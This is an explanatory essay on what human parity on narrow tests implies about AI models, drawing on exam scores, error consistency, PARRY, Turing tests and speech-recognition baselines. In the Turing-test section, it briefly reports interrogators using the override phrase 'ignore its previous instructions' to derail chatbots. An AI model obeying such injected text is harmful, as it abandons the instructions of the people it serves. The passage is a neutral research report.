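# What Matching Human Outputs on a Narrow Test Shows About an AI Model

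## What is being inferred when a model matches people on a test?

In AI evaluation, human parity is a score equal to or better than that of a stated group of people on a stated test under stated conditions. Developers often compare the scores of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with human scores. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on American admission exams such as the SAT and LSAT with the spread of human scores, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues recount in *Position* (2025). Most such tests have a narrow output channel, meaning that they collect only a letter, a number, a transcript or a short text and don't show what else the test-taker could have done. Whether a match on such a test is real is a separate question from how far it supports claims about the model's wider ability or understanding.

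A clear example comes from the Médico Interno Residente (MIR), Spain's national exam for doctors who want to train as specialists. Each question has four options and one right answer. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave several models the 203 valid questions from the January 2026 exam. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the official answer on 197 (97.0%), the same number as medical faculty who answered the same questions. The average candidate got about 65%.

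It is a short way from there to "the model understands medicine", but there are three steps in it:

1. The scores match, so the outputs match.
2. The outputs match, so the ability matches.
3. The ability matches, so performance elsewhere will match.

Each inference can fail even if the others hold. Sonnet and the faculty may have missed different questions. It may be possible to pick the right letters using little of what a doctor knows. And a real ability to answer written questions may not carry over to patients, whose cases don't come with four options to choose from. García-Hidalgo and colleagues take their data to support only the claim that the recorded answers agree with the official key, and they treat clinical competence as untested.

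*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that supporting each step separately is not enough, because the conclusion of one study must also match the premise of the next. Using the same term for both can hide a mismatch. For example, one study may establish an ability to choose among supplied answers to written questions, while the next assumes an ability to practise medicine, and both abilities may be called "medical reasoning". Reynolds describes a similar failure in law. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

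A test score can predict how a model will do on further questions from the same set. For example, a model that gets 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions right should get about 60% of further questions from that set right, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Real tasks don't come from that set, so the score may overestimate or underestimate how well the model does on them.

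### How much an answer can carry

A rough measure of a channel's width is the number of bits that can pass through it. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. A four-option answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 100 such answers carry at most 200 bits, about what a computer uses to store 25 characters of plain text. The answers to the whole MIR paper carry at most 406 bits.

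Scoring discards most of the information in a test-taker's answers. A grader who records only whether each answer is right keeps at most one bit per question, and one who reports only the total keeps fewer than eight bits for the entire 203-question exam, because there are only 204 possible totals. When two test-takers both score 197, the match shows only that each got six questions wrong, and there are about 90 billion ways to choose those six.

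A test with narrow answers can still be hard. Choosing a single letter can take a great deal of work, and nobody gets 197 out of 203 by guessing. But a narrow answer limits how much of that work an examiner can see. On a ward, a doctor has to decide what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out and change course when the first treatment fails. An answer sheet records none of this, for the model or for the faculty. The width of an answer also doesn't determine how strong it is as evidence. A whole number between 0 and 999 carries just under 10 bits, but as the answer to a hard, unpublished problem it may be better evidence of ability than several pages of fluent prose.

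### Same score, same errors, same to a judge

"The outputs match" can mean several things, and they already come apart on a test of five questions. Suppose a doctor and two models hand in these answers:

| Question | Correct answer | Doctor | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | A | D | C |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | B | B | D | B |
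| Score | | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The doctor, Model A and Model B each miss one question, so their accuracy is equal. The doctor and Model B both miss question 2, but they choose different wrong answers. Model A gets question 2 right and misses question 5.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this difference, which they call error consistency. It starts from the share of questions on which two test-takers are both right or both wrong, and then subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors fall independently, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Error consistency, written κ, is

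κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here both accuracies are 0.8, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The doctor and Model A agree on three questions out of five, which gives κ = (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, slightly worse than chance. The doctor and Model B agree on all five, so κ = 1. (Five questions are far too few to conclude anything from; the example only shows the arithmetic.)

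Indistinguishability differs because it involves a judge. It means that a specified judge, with specified evidence, cannot tell the model's outputs from people's better than by chance. The Turing test made this kind of comparison famous. A judge who knows nothing about the five questions cannot pick out the doctor's sheet. If the judge learns that nearly all doctors miss question 2, Model A's sheet looks odd, even though the sheets haven't changed. Whether the outputs are indistinguishable therefore depends partly on the judge.

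Models often match people's accuracy but make different errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with convolutional neural networks, which were then the standard image-recognition systems. On ordinary photographs, both were right about 96% of the time. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, error consistency between people and networks was close to zero, while people agreed with each other well beyond chance. The networks agreed with one another even more than people did. Newer vision models are closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of test images unlike those in the models' training data, found error consistency with people between 0.15 and 0.45.

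People also differ from one another, so those numbers should not be judged against 1. In the visual task of *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between two human observers averaged 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The measure also breaks down where parity claims are most common. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ is undefined when neither side makes errors and cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart. Even a high κ would not show that the model and people reached their answers in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list.

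Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues report in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* (2026) that OpenAI's model o1 and a panel of specialists each got 99 of 105 clinical-case questions right on the previous MIR exam, held in January 2025. Across the whole exam, o1 got 10 of the 13 hardest questions right and the specialists got 9. On the 36 next hardest, o1 got 32 and the specialists got 34. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

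The 2026 exams allow a firmer comparison, though with candidates rather than faculty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues took 828 questions from the medical, nursing, psychology and pharmacy papers and ranked them twice, by the share of candidates who got each one right and by the share of 12 model configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. A perfect match was unlikely, because all 12 configurations got the same 81% of the questions right, which left little to rank. The researchers therefore simulated a panel that finds the same questions hard as people do but performs better overall, and its correlation was 0.63. There were also 147 questions that every configuration got right but fewer than half the candidates did, compared with 51 in the simulation. The models' wrong answers were more like those of candidates. When models erred,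 they chose the most popular human mistake 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if they had spread their errors over the wrong options as candidates did. Each configuration ran only once, but the difficulty results count against the idea that a model is like a candidate who has studied harder.

### How far a pass should move an opinion

Passing a test can be strong or weak evidence that a model has an ability, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong. This ratio is the probability that a system with the ability passes, divided by the probability that a system without it passes. Multiplying the pre-test odds that the model has the ability by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

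If 90% of systems with an ability pass a test, and 80% of systems without it also pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. A pass then raises a 50% prior probability that a system has the ability to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%. If only 5% of systems without the ability pass, the ratio is 18, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to 18 / 19, or about 95%. The model's score and the human score can be the same in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the pass rate among systems without the ability, which a bare report of human parity does not include.

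The conclusion also depends on how likely the claim seemed before the test. Someone who gave it only a 10% chance would reach about 67% after a pass on the demanding test and about 11% after a pass on the lenient one. The lenient test is better for ruling an ability out than for establishing it, because a fail is more informative than a pass. A fail would lower a 50% chance to 33%.

Sühr and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic, using the psychologist Paul Meehl's idea that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger" of being refuted. Their example of a weak test is inferring that a model has a human-like personality because its average scores on a questionnaire resemble people's. Human averages sit near the middle of the five-point scale, and the scoring reverses some of the items. If it reverses half of them, a respondent who ticks "strongly agree" every time also lands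 in the middle, with an average of exactly 3.

The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A score of 197 out of 203 is overwhelming evidence of medical knowledge if the alternative is that the model is guessing. If the alternative is that the model is very good at written exam questions of this sort, the score is hardly evidence for anything wider, because both explanations predict it. Two descriptions can fit every observed case but predict different results on the next, a problem Reynolds traces to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Another thousand questions of the same kind would not help us choose between the two explanations, but a question on which they predict different results would.

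Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. The "construct" is the ability named in the claim, such as clinical reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly, so the score has to stand in for it. Benchmarks often lack evidence of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of it and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

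### Why the inference usually works for people

Examiners have long relied on narrow tests without much trouble, mainly because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a re-analysis of more than 400 studies in which the scores correlated positively every time, and a single general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. The cause of this pattern is still unknown, but examiners can use it to infer a fair amount about a person's other abilities from a small sample.

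For doctors, there is also direct evidence that exam scores are associated with later outcomes. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked results on the American licensing exam to 150,907 patients of 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher went with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%), after adjustment for characteristics of the patients, physicians and hospitals. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* connects weak results in postgraduate exams with later professional sanctions. The American effect is modest, and the exam was not the only check on those physicians. They also had medical degrees, and an examiner who reads a doctor's score already knows a good deal about how the doctor achieved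 it.

There is some evidence that abilities go together in models as they do in people, but the question is still open. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one number per model predicts scores on most benchmarks well, although some models are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found positive correlations throughout. The common component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group had only four models, so the decline is suggestive at best.

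Benchmark scores may correlate across models for different reasons than test scores correlate across people. Krakauer lists overlapping training data, developers optimising for known benchmarks, and later models being better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. If so, a high score on one benchmark suggests that the model is large, and the forecast for another benchmark is based on how large models have usually done there. That forecast can be good, but all of these correlations are between benchmarks, and none involves anything like the Pennsylvania patients.

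## If judges cannot tell the outputs apart, are they the same?

Unlike an exam, a conversation has no answer key, so researchers who want to know whether a program talks like a person usually ask judges to tell the two apart. If the judges do no better than guessing, the outputs may be alike, or the judges may have missed a difference. Researchers at Stanford University ran experiments of this kind in the early 1970s and then checked which of these had happened.

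### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The program was PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia in a psychiatric interview. According to Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, PARRY searched each typed sentence for word patterns that marked it as hostile, friendly or neutral. Insults raised its number for anger, threats raised its number for fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered these numbers. The program then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, based on the numbers and the topics so far. If it recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued the current topic or changed the subject. A strong version expressed delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version only dropped suspicious hints.

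The fullest account of the tests is a draft chapter, *Validation* (1973), by Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who led the project. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospital patient whom the ward's staff had diagnosed as paranoid. They used a teletype, a typewriter that sends and prints messages, so they could not see or hear who was replying. A computer stored each message until the sender had finished it, which hid the rhythm of the typing. Nobody told the psychiatrists until afterwards that one of the patients might be a program.

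Only three real patients took part, and one of them sat for six interviews, so most of the patient data came from one man. A colleague of Colby's, Sylvia Weber, also helped PARRY by reading the interviewers' messages before they reached the program and retyping any that contained misspellings or characters it could not handle. She did not edit PARRY's replies, and nobody corrected the messages sent to the patients. Colby thought this difference unimportant, although the same chapter describes algorithms as very sensitive to small errors of this kind.

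At first Colby's team asked only how paranoid each interviewee seemed. The eight interviewers and 33 other psychiatrists, who read the transcripts, rated PARRY and a paranoid patient on a scale from 0 to 9. Of the 35 who did not give the two a tie, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid, a nearly even split. The scale was clearly sensitive to some differences, because interviews with patients who were not paranoid got almost all zeros. But judges rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid, and these differences largely cancelled in the combined figures.

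The team then sent each of 100 psychiatrists two transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and asked which was which. Colby called this the machine question. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). Psychiatrists might know patients but not computers, so the team also asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%).

The interviewers' comments suggest why the program was hard to spot. When one psychiatrist asked PARRY "How do you mean?", it replied "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense as an answer. The psychiatrist remarked only that the question hadn't worked very well, and left the patient's overall paranoia rating at the maximum of 9. A few lines later PARRY gave another irrelevant reply, and the psychiatrist suggested that the patient might be too defensive to answer directly. This interviewer did not know that a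 program was involved, but readers who did know had the same problem, because paranoid patients are often evasive and an evasive reply is therefore weak evidence of a machine.

### A program that paid no attention to the questions

Colby's team next built a negative control, a system they knew lacked the ability in question. This program, RANDOM-PARRY, picked its replies at random from PARRY's stock of sentences, regardless of what the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team sent the transcripts, paired with patient interviews, to 200 others. Of the 69 who answered the machine question, 34 (49%) correctly identified the program. *Validation* concludes that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

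RANDOM-PARRY could not follow a conversation, yet it fooled about as many psychiatrists as PARRY did. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so PARRY's success on the machine question is hardly evidence that it could follow a conversation. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference of about 20 percentage points between the two programs, so PARRY may have been somewhat harder to spot, but the machine-question results don't show that it was.

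More detailed questions did reveal differences. The team sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them to rate every reply on four of twelve scales, without asking which interviewee was the machine. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, report significant differences between PARRY and the patients on seven of the twelve. PARRY scored higher for failing to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The patients scored higher for delusions, averaging 3.06 against PARRY's 1.51.

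The team used only four of the scales for RANDOM-PARRY, which differed from the patients on three of them. It averaged almost three points above the patients on thought disorder, while PARRY had averaged about one and a half points above them in the earlier comparison. PARRY was rated significantly less bizarre than RANDOM-PARRY. The two programs did not differ significantly on failing to understand language, even though RANDOM-PARRY's replies did not depend on the questions.

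Psychiatrists could report differences between the transcripts when asked about thought disorder or anger, but could not use them to guess correctly which interviewee was the machine. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1975) agreed that asking judges to identify the machine is not a stringent test, because nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so judges accept almost anything as human. The first report had already conceded that PARRY would fail if the interviewers were experts in both psychiatry and computing, which limits its main finding that expert judges could not tell the program from a patient.

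### The best that any judge could do

There is an exact way to separate what the outputs contain from what a judge gets out of them. Imagine a list of every output that a person or a model might produce in some setting, with the probability of each. Write P(x) for the probability that the person produces output x, and Q(x) for the probability that the model does. The total variation distance between the two, or TV, is half the sum of all the gaps:

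TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance between two sources' output distributions, P and Q, is 0 if the sources produce every output equally often and 1 if they have no possible output in common. For any set of outputs, we can compare how often each source produces an output in that set. The distance equals the largest such difference across all possible sets.

Now suppose that a judge sees a single output, which is equally likely to have come from either source. Any strategy amounts to choosing a set A of outputs to call human and calling everything else the model's. The judge is right about the person with probability P(A) and about the model with probability 1 − Q(A), so

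accuracy = ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

The gap P(A) − Q(A) is at most TV, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV. A skilled enough judge can therefore do better than guessing unless TV is 0.

Suppose that 30% of people's short answers contain a typing error, that 5% of a model's do, and that the answers are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.25, and the best accuracy is 62.5%. A judge can reach it by attributing every answer with an error to a person and every other answer to the model. A judge who doesn't notice typing errors will be right half the time, even though the answers are just as different.

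PARRY's judges saw two outputs side by side. In principle, this can't be harder than judging a single output, because a judge can ignore one of the two. If an ideal judge scores near 50% on pairs, that is therefore at least as strong a sign of similarity as the same score on single outputs.

Discarding part of the output can never raise TV, because a judge who sees the whole output can ignore that part and do at least as well as any judge who sees only the rest. If someone runs a spellchecker over all the answers in the example, TV falls from 0.25 to 0, and no judge can beat chance. The spellchecker has removed the only difference between the model's answers and the human ones, without making the model any more like a person.

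If judges can tell two sources apart from a letter or a short text, the full outputs must also differ, but if they can't, the full outputs may be identical or may have nothing in common beyond the part shown. For instance, if the interviewers' questions are removed from the Stanford transcripts, a RANDOM-PARRY interview becomes a string of sentences from PARRY's own stock, which differ from PARRY's replies only in order and frequency. Readers need the questions to see that RANDOM-PARRY fails to answer them.

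### How many judgements it takes to show that there is no difference

Even for the judges and transcripts that Colby's team used, a score of 51% correct does not show that the judges were guessing. With 41 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35.9% to 66.5%. The result is consistent with psychiatrists who can spot PARRY almost two times out of three, and with psychiatrists who usually mistake it for the patient.

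An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and rejects it only if the data would then be very surprising. A small study therefore helps researchers who hope to find the outputs "indistinguishable". With 41 judges, at least 28 have to be right for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If psychiatrists in general could pick out PARRY 60% of the time, a group of 41 would reach 28 correct answers less than one time in five. The rest of the time, the researchers would report that the experts had failed to tell the difference.

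An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, and the test assumes the difference is at least that large until the data rule it out. If the margin is five percentage points either side of 50%, they have to reject both an accuracy of 45% or below and an accuracy of 55% or above. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval must fit between 45% and 55%.

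Suppose the judges really are guessing, and the researchers want an 80% chance of being able to show it. The number of independent judgements they need is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860.

Here 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, 1.282 comes from the 80% target, 0.25 is the variance of a fair guess and 0.05 is the margin. The two groups who answered the machine question about PARRY made 108 judgements in total. A margin of ten percentage points would cut the number of judgements needed to roughly 215, but judges who are right 58% of the time could then count as guessing.

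The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. PARRY's judges read transcripts from only eight pairs of interviews, and RANDOM-PARRY's from only two interviews with the program. If a reply in one of these interviews revealed the program, every judge who received that transcript had the same advantage. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow, and adding more judges would not make up for having so few conversations.

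### When judges prefer the machine

Modern language models have done much better than PARRY in a harder setting. In the version of the Turing test that most people have in mind, an interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The participants took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. Interrogators exchanged text messages with two witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, and the program delayed the models' replies according to message length.

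The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the persona condition, each model had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, each model had background information and instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that works by simple rules, served as a check that the interrogators could spot an obvious machine. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

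| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine 77% of the time, so the test passed a check that the Stanford machine question had failed. Because the interrogators were not always guessing, their failure to identify GPT-4.5 is more informative than the psychiatrists' failure to identify PARRY. Philosophers have argued for decades over what such a result shows about intelligence, but it does show that a model with the right prompt can pass for a person in a short text conversation with a stranger.

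GPT-4.5's 73% win rate nevertheless shows that the two witnesses were distinguishable. If they had been alike in every respect the interrogators could use, each would have been judged human in half the games. The interrogators were right only 27% of the time, which is as far from chance as 73%, and reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. The verdicts therefore carried a good deal of information about which witness was which, although the interrogators usually misidentified them.

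Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might well win more often because of personality or manner, so a successful machine need only seem more human than most of its rivals. This is a fair point about passing, which requires only that interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. The 73% result is consistent with GPT-4.5 being like one unusually convincing participant, but not with it being like the participants as a group, because two witnesses picked at random from that group would each have an even chance of winning.

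Alan Turing's first description of the game, in 1950, used this kind of comparison. In *Validation*'s reading, one set of judges tries to tell a woman from a man pretending to be a woman, and another set faces a woman and a computer. The computer succeeds if judges are wrong about it as often as they are about the man. By that standard, a machine that fools judges much more often than the man does is a better impostor but is not equivalent to him.

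LLaMa-3.1's 56% is closer to 50% but does not count as a tie under the five-point margin. It comes from 247 games, with a 90% confidence interval of about 51% to 61%. It also averages Prolific participants, who took LLaMa for the human in 65% of games, significantly more than half, and undergraduates, who did so in 45%. The undergraduates were talking to fellow students and could ask about campus life or local slang, which may have helped them. As with the strong and weak versions of PARRY, the overall figure is near 50% partly because opposite results cancel out.

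The result also depends on how the model was prompted, and perhaps on what the interrogators asked. GPT-4.5 was judged human 36% of the time without a persona and 73% with one, and GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

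Five minutes is a short time, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for LLaMa-3.1 and 17% for ELIZA. The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages as the five-minute ones. An ideal judge would do at least as well with the extra text, since they could ignore everything after the first five minutes, but these interrogators still could not reliably tell the person from GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1.

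### Differences that judges miss

Judges can differ in how accurately they identify the source of the same text. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, half of them with human witnesses. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while 109 undergraduates who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. The undergraduates judged the most convincing GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases, compared with only 58.2% for the real people.

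The students may have been worse at the task because they were a different group of people, recruited from a university while the interrogators came from social media. The interrogators could also choose their questions and see how quickly the answers came. Still, the students could read the full text of conversations that had let the interrogators beat chance. PARRY's judges, like the students, read someone else's interview and could not follow up a suspicious reply.

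Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to two language models. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, both well below chance. Reversing all of GPT-3.5's verdicts would have made them 68.6% accurate, better than those of the people who had conducted the conversations. So the transcripts contained enough information for fairly accurate verdicts, and GPT-3.5's verdicts were related to some of that information, but in the wrong direction.

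Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, built an experiment around this distinction. A judge can fail because the text contains no trace of its source, which they call a failure of encoding, or because the judge does not use a trace that is there, which they call a failure of readout. TV is zero only in the first case, but an ordinary Turing test gives the same result in both.

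The texts were answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which test-takers read short scenes involving something such as irony, deception or misunderstanding and explain why a character said or did something. The researchers collected answers from people and from GPT-5, kept only those that earned full marks, and made 120 pairs, each with one human and one GPT-5 answer to the same story. Then 1,920 people judged one pair each. Half had to find the human answer and the other half the AI's. The researchers had done the same in an earlier round with GPT-4.

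The researchers measured 12 features of every answer, including its length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the differences between the two answers in each pair. The classifier identified the source 92.5% of the time for GPT-5 and 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4's were, but still easy to distinguish from human answers using the right features.

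The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on TV. If the two answers in a pair are independent, a judge of pairs can be right at most 1 − ½(1 − TV)² of the time. An accuracy of 92.5% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.61, which means the best possible judge of single answers would be right at least 81% of the time. At the bottom of the classifier's confidence interval, 87.5%, these figures fall to 0.5 and 75%. A classifier can only give a lower bound, so if this one had failed, the answers might still have differed in ways that its 12 features did not capture.

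People did much worse. Zhao and colleagues measured how well they could tell the sources apart using d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is zero for a judge who can't and accounts for any habit of favouring the first or second answer. It was 0.77 for people looking for the AI's answer and 0.27 for people looking for the human one. A judge with no such habit would be right about 65% and 55% of the time at these values. Both results were significantly above chance, so people could tell the sources apart to some extent. With 41 judges instead of 960, the weaker result would probably have looked like guessing.

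GPT-5 judged the same pairs far better, with a d′ of 2.09 when looking for the AI's answer and 2.01 when looking for the human one. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% right. This helps confirm the classifier's result, because the researchers had fitted the classifier to these particular answers, whereas GPT-5 had only the story and the two texts. The most informative cues were mundane. People made more typing errors, and GPT-5 used more punctuation. As a judge, GPT-5 used both cues correctly.

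Human judges, by contrast, still gave weight to length. Length had been a good clue with GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's answers were not longer. Judges may have been applying a rule they had learned from older chatbots. Judges who often used chatbots were better at identifying the AI's answer and relied more on typing errors and punctuation. A finding that people can't spot a model's writing may therefore stop being true as they get used to it, even if the model doesn't change.

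GPT-4 was poor at telling its own answers from human ones. It did better than chance when asked to find the AI's answer (d′ = 0.79), but worse than chance when asked to find the human's (d′ = −1.11), because it then treated the longer answer as the human's. Length did distinguish the answers, but GPT-4 used it in opposite ways in the two tasks.

A judge who can tell the outputs apart doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks an ability either. Every answer in the experiment, from both people and GPT-5, had already earned full marks for explaining what the character was doing. Differences in typing errors and punctuation gave GPT-5 away, and these have little to do with whether it understood the stories. The researchers had not asked GPT-5 to write like a person, and a version told to make typing errors might have been much harder to identify.

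## Which people does the model match?

A claim of human parity depends on which people the evaluators measured. On the 2026 MIR exam, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied with medical faculty and finished far ahead of the average candidate. Those two groups differed in experience, but groups with the same job can also perform quite differently. In 2016 and 2017, two companies each had professionals transcribe the same phone calls. The first company's software matched the company's own transcribers but was well behind the second company's transcribers on half of the test.

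### Two measurements of human error

Engineers usually score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They line the transcript up with a reference version and count the words it replaces (S), leaves out (D) and adds (I). They then divide by N, the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a speaker says the ten words "well I think we should leave the dog at home", and the transcript reads "I think we should leave a dog at home now". The transcript leaves out "well", replaces "the" with "a" and adds "now", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. None of these errors matters much, but a transcript whose only error was "shouldn't" instead of "should" would score 10% and mean the opposite of what the speaker said.

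In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested Microsoft's system on a standard set of American telephone calls from 2000. In one part, Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system's error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. Each part has a little over 21,000 words, so the system made about 21 fewer errors on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome.

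The human figures came from a commercial vendor that already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week. One week the researchers added the test calls to the vendor's work without comment. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected mistakes.

Until then, the usual figure for human error on such calls was 4%, which Xiong and colleagues could trace only to a "personal communication". The 5.9% they measured themselves seemed high to researchers at IBM, who arranged another measurement. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three people at the transcription company Appen transcribe the calls independently, and a fourth, more senior person check each transcript.

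| Who or what transcribed the calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |

IBM used the best of its three transcribers as the human standard, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. On CallHome, Microsoft's system made about 60% more errors than this person, a difference of roughly 900 words. Choosing the best transcriber makes the standard harder to meet, but the choice hardly matters on CallHome, where even the weakest of the three made far fewer errors than either company's system. The gap was much smaller on Switchboard, where IBM's system beat one of the three. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within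 reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

The extra checking can't explain the gap between the two human baselines. Microsoft's vendor also used a second listener, and IBM's transcribers had CallHome error rates of 8.7% or lower before anyone checked their work. But IBM's transcribers were specially selected and worked under better conditions. Appen picked native speakers of American English who had done well on earlier projects, and taught them the transcription rules for these recordings. The transcribers played the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of it.

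Microsoft's transcribers, by contrast, were doing routine commercial work. They heard the same audio segments as the software, which were short sentences or fragments from one side of the call. Xiong and colleagues point out that this made the speakers easier to separate but the task harder, because the two sides of the conversation were not interleaved. Saon and colleagues mention no such restriction, so IBM's transcribers may have been able to follow the whole conversation.

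Most of the CallHome difference came from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. Transcribers can easily skip an "and" or an "it" in casual speech, especially when working quickly. The gap therefore looks more like a difference in care or instructions than in how well the transcribers heard the speech.

Both baselines are useful. A business thinking of replacing its transcription vendor needs to know how the vendor performs in an ordinary week, while someone who wants to know whether software can follow a family phone call as well as an attentive person needs IBM's figure. Xiong and colleagues had been clear that they were measuring ordinary professional work, but their title did not make this clear. For the journal version, they changed it to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and described the baseline in the abstract as "commercial bulk transcription".

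In 2017, Microsoft announced that a newer system had reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber. Switchboard was also the part of the test that favored the software. As Saon and colleagues note, 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the standard training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. The rest of the training data resembled Switchboard far more than CallHome.

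### Mistakes that look alike

*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) compares the errors of Microsoft's best system with those of the commercial vendor. The most frequent errors were largely the same for both. Similarly, IBM's system and its best transcriber both confused "was" with "is" and often dropped "it" and "I".

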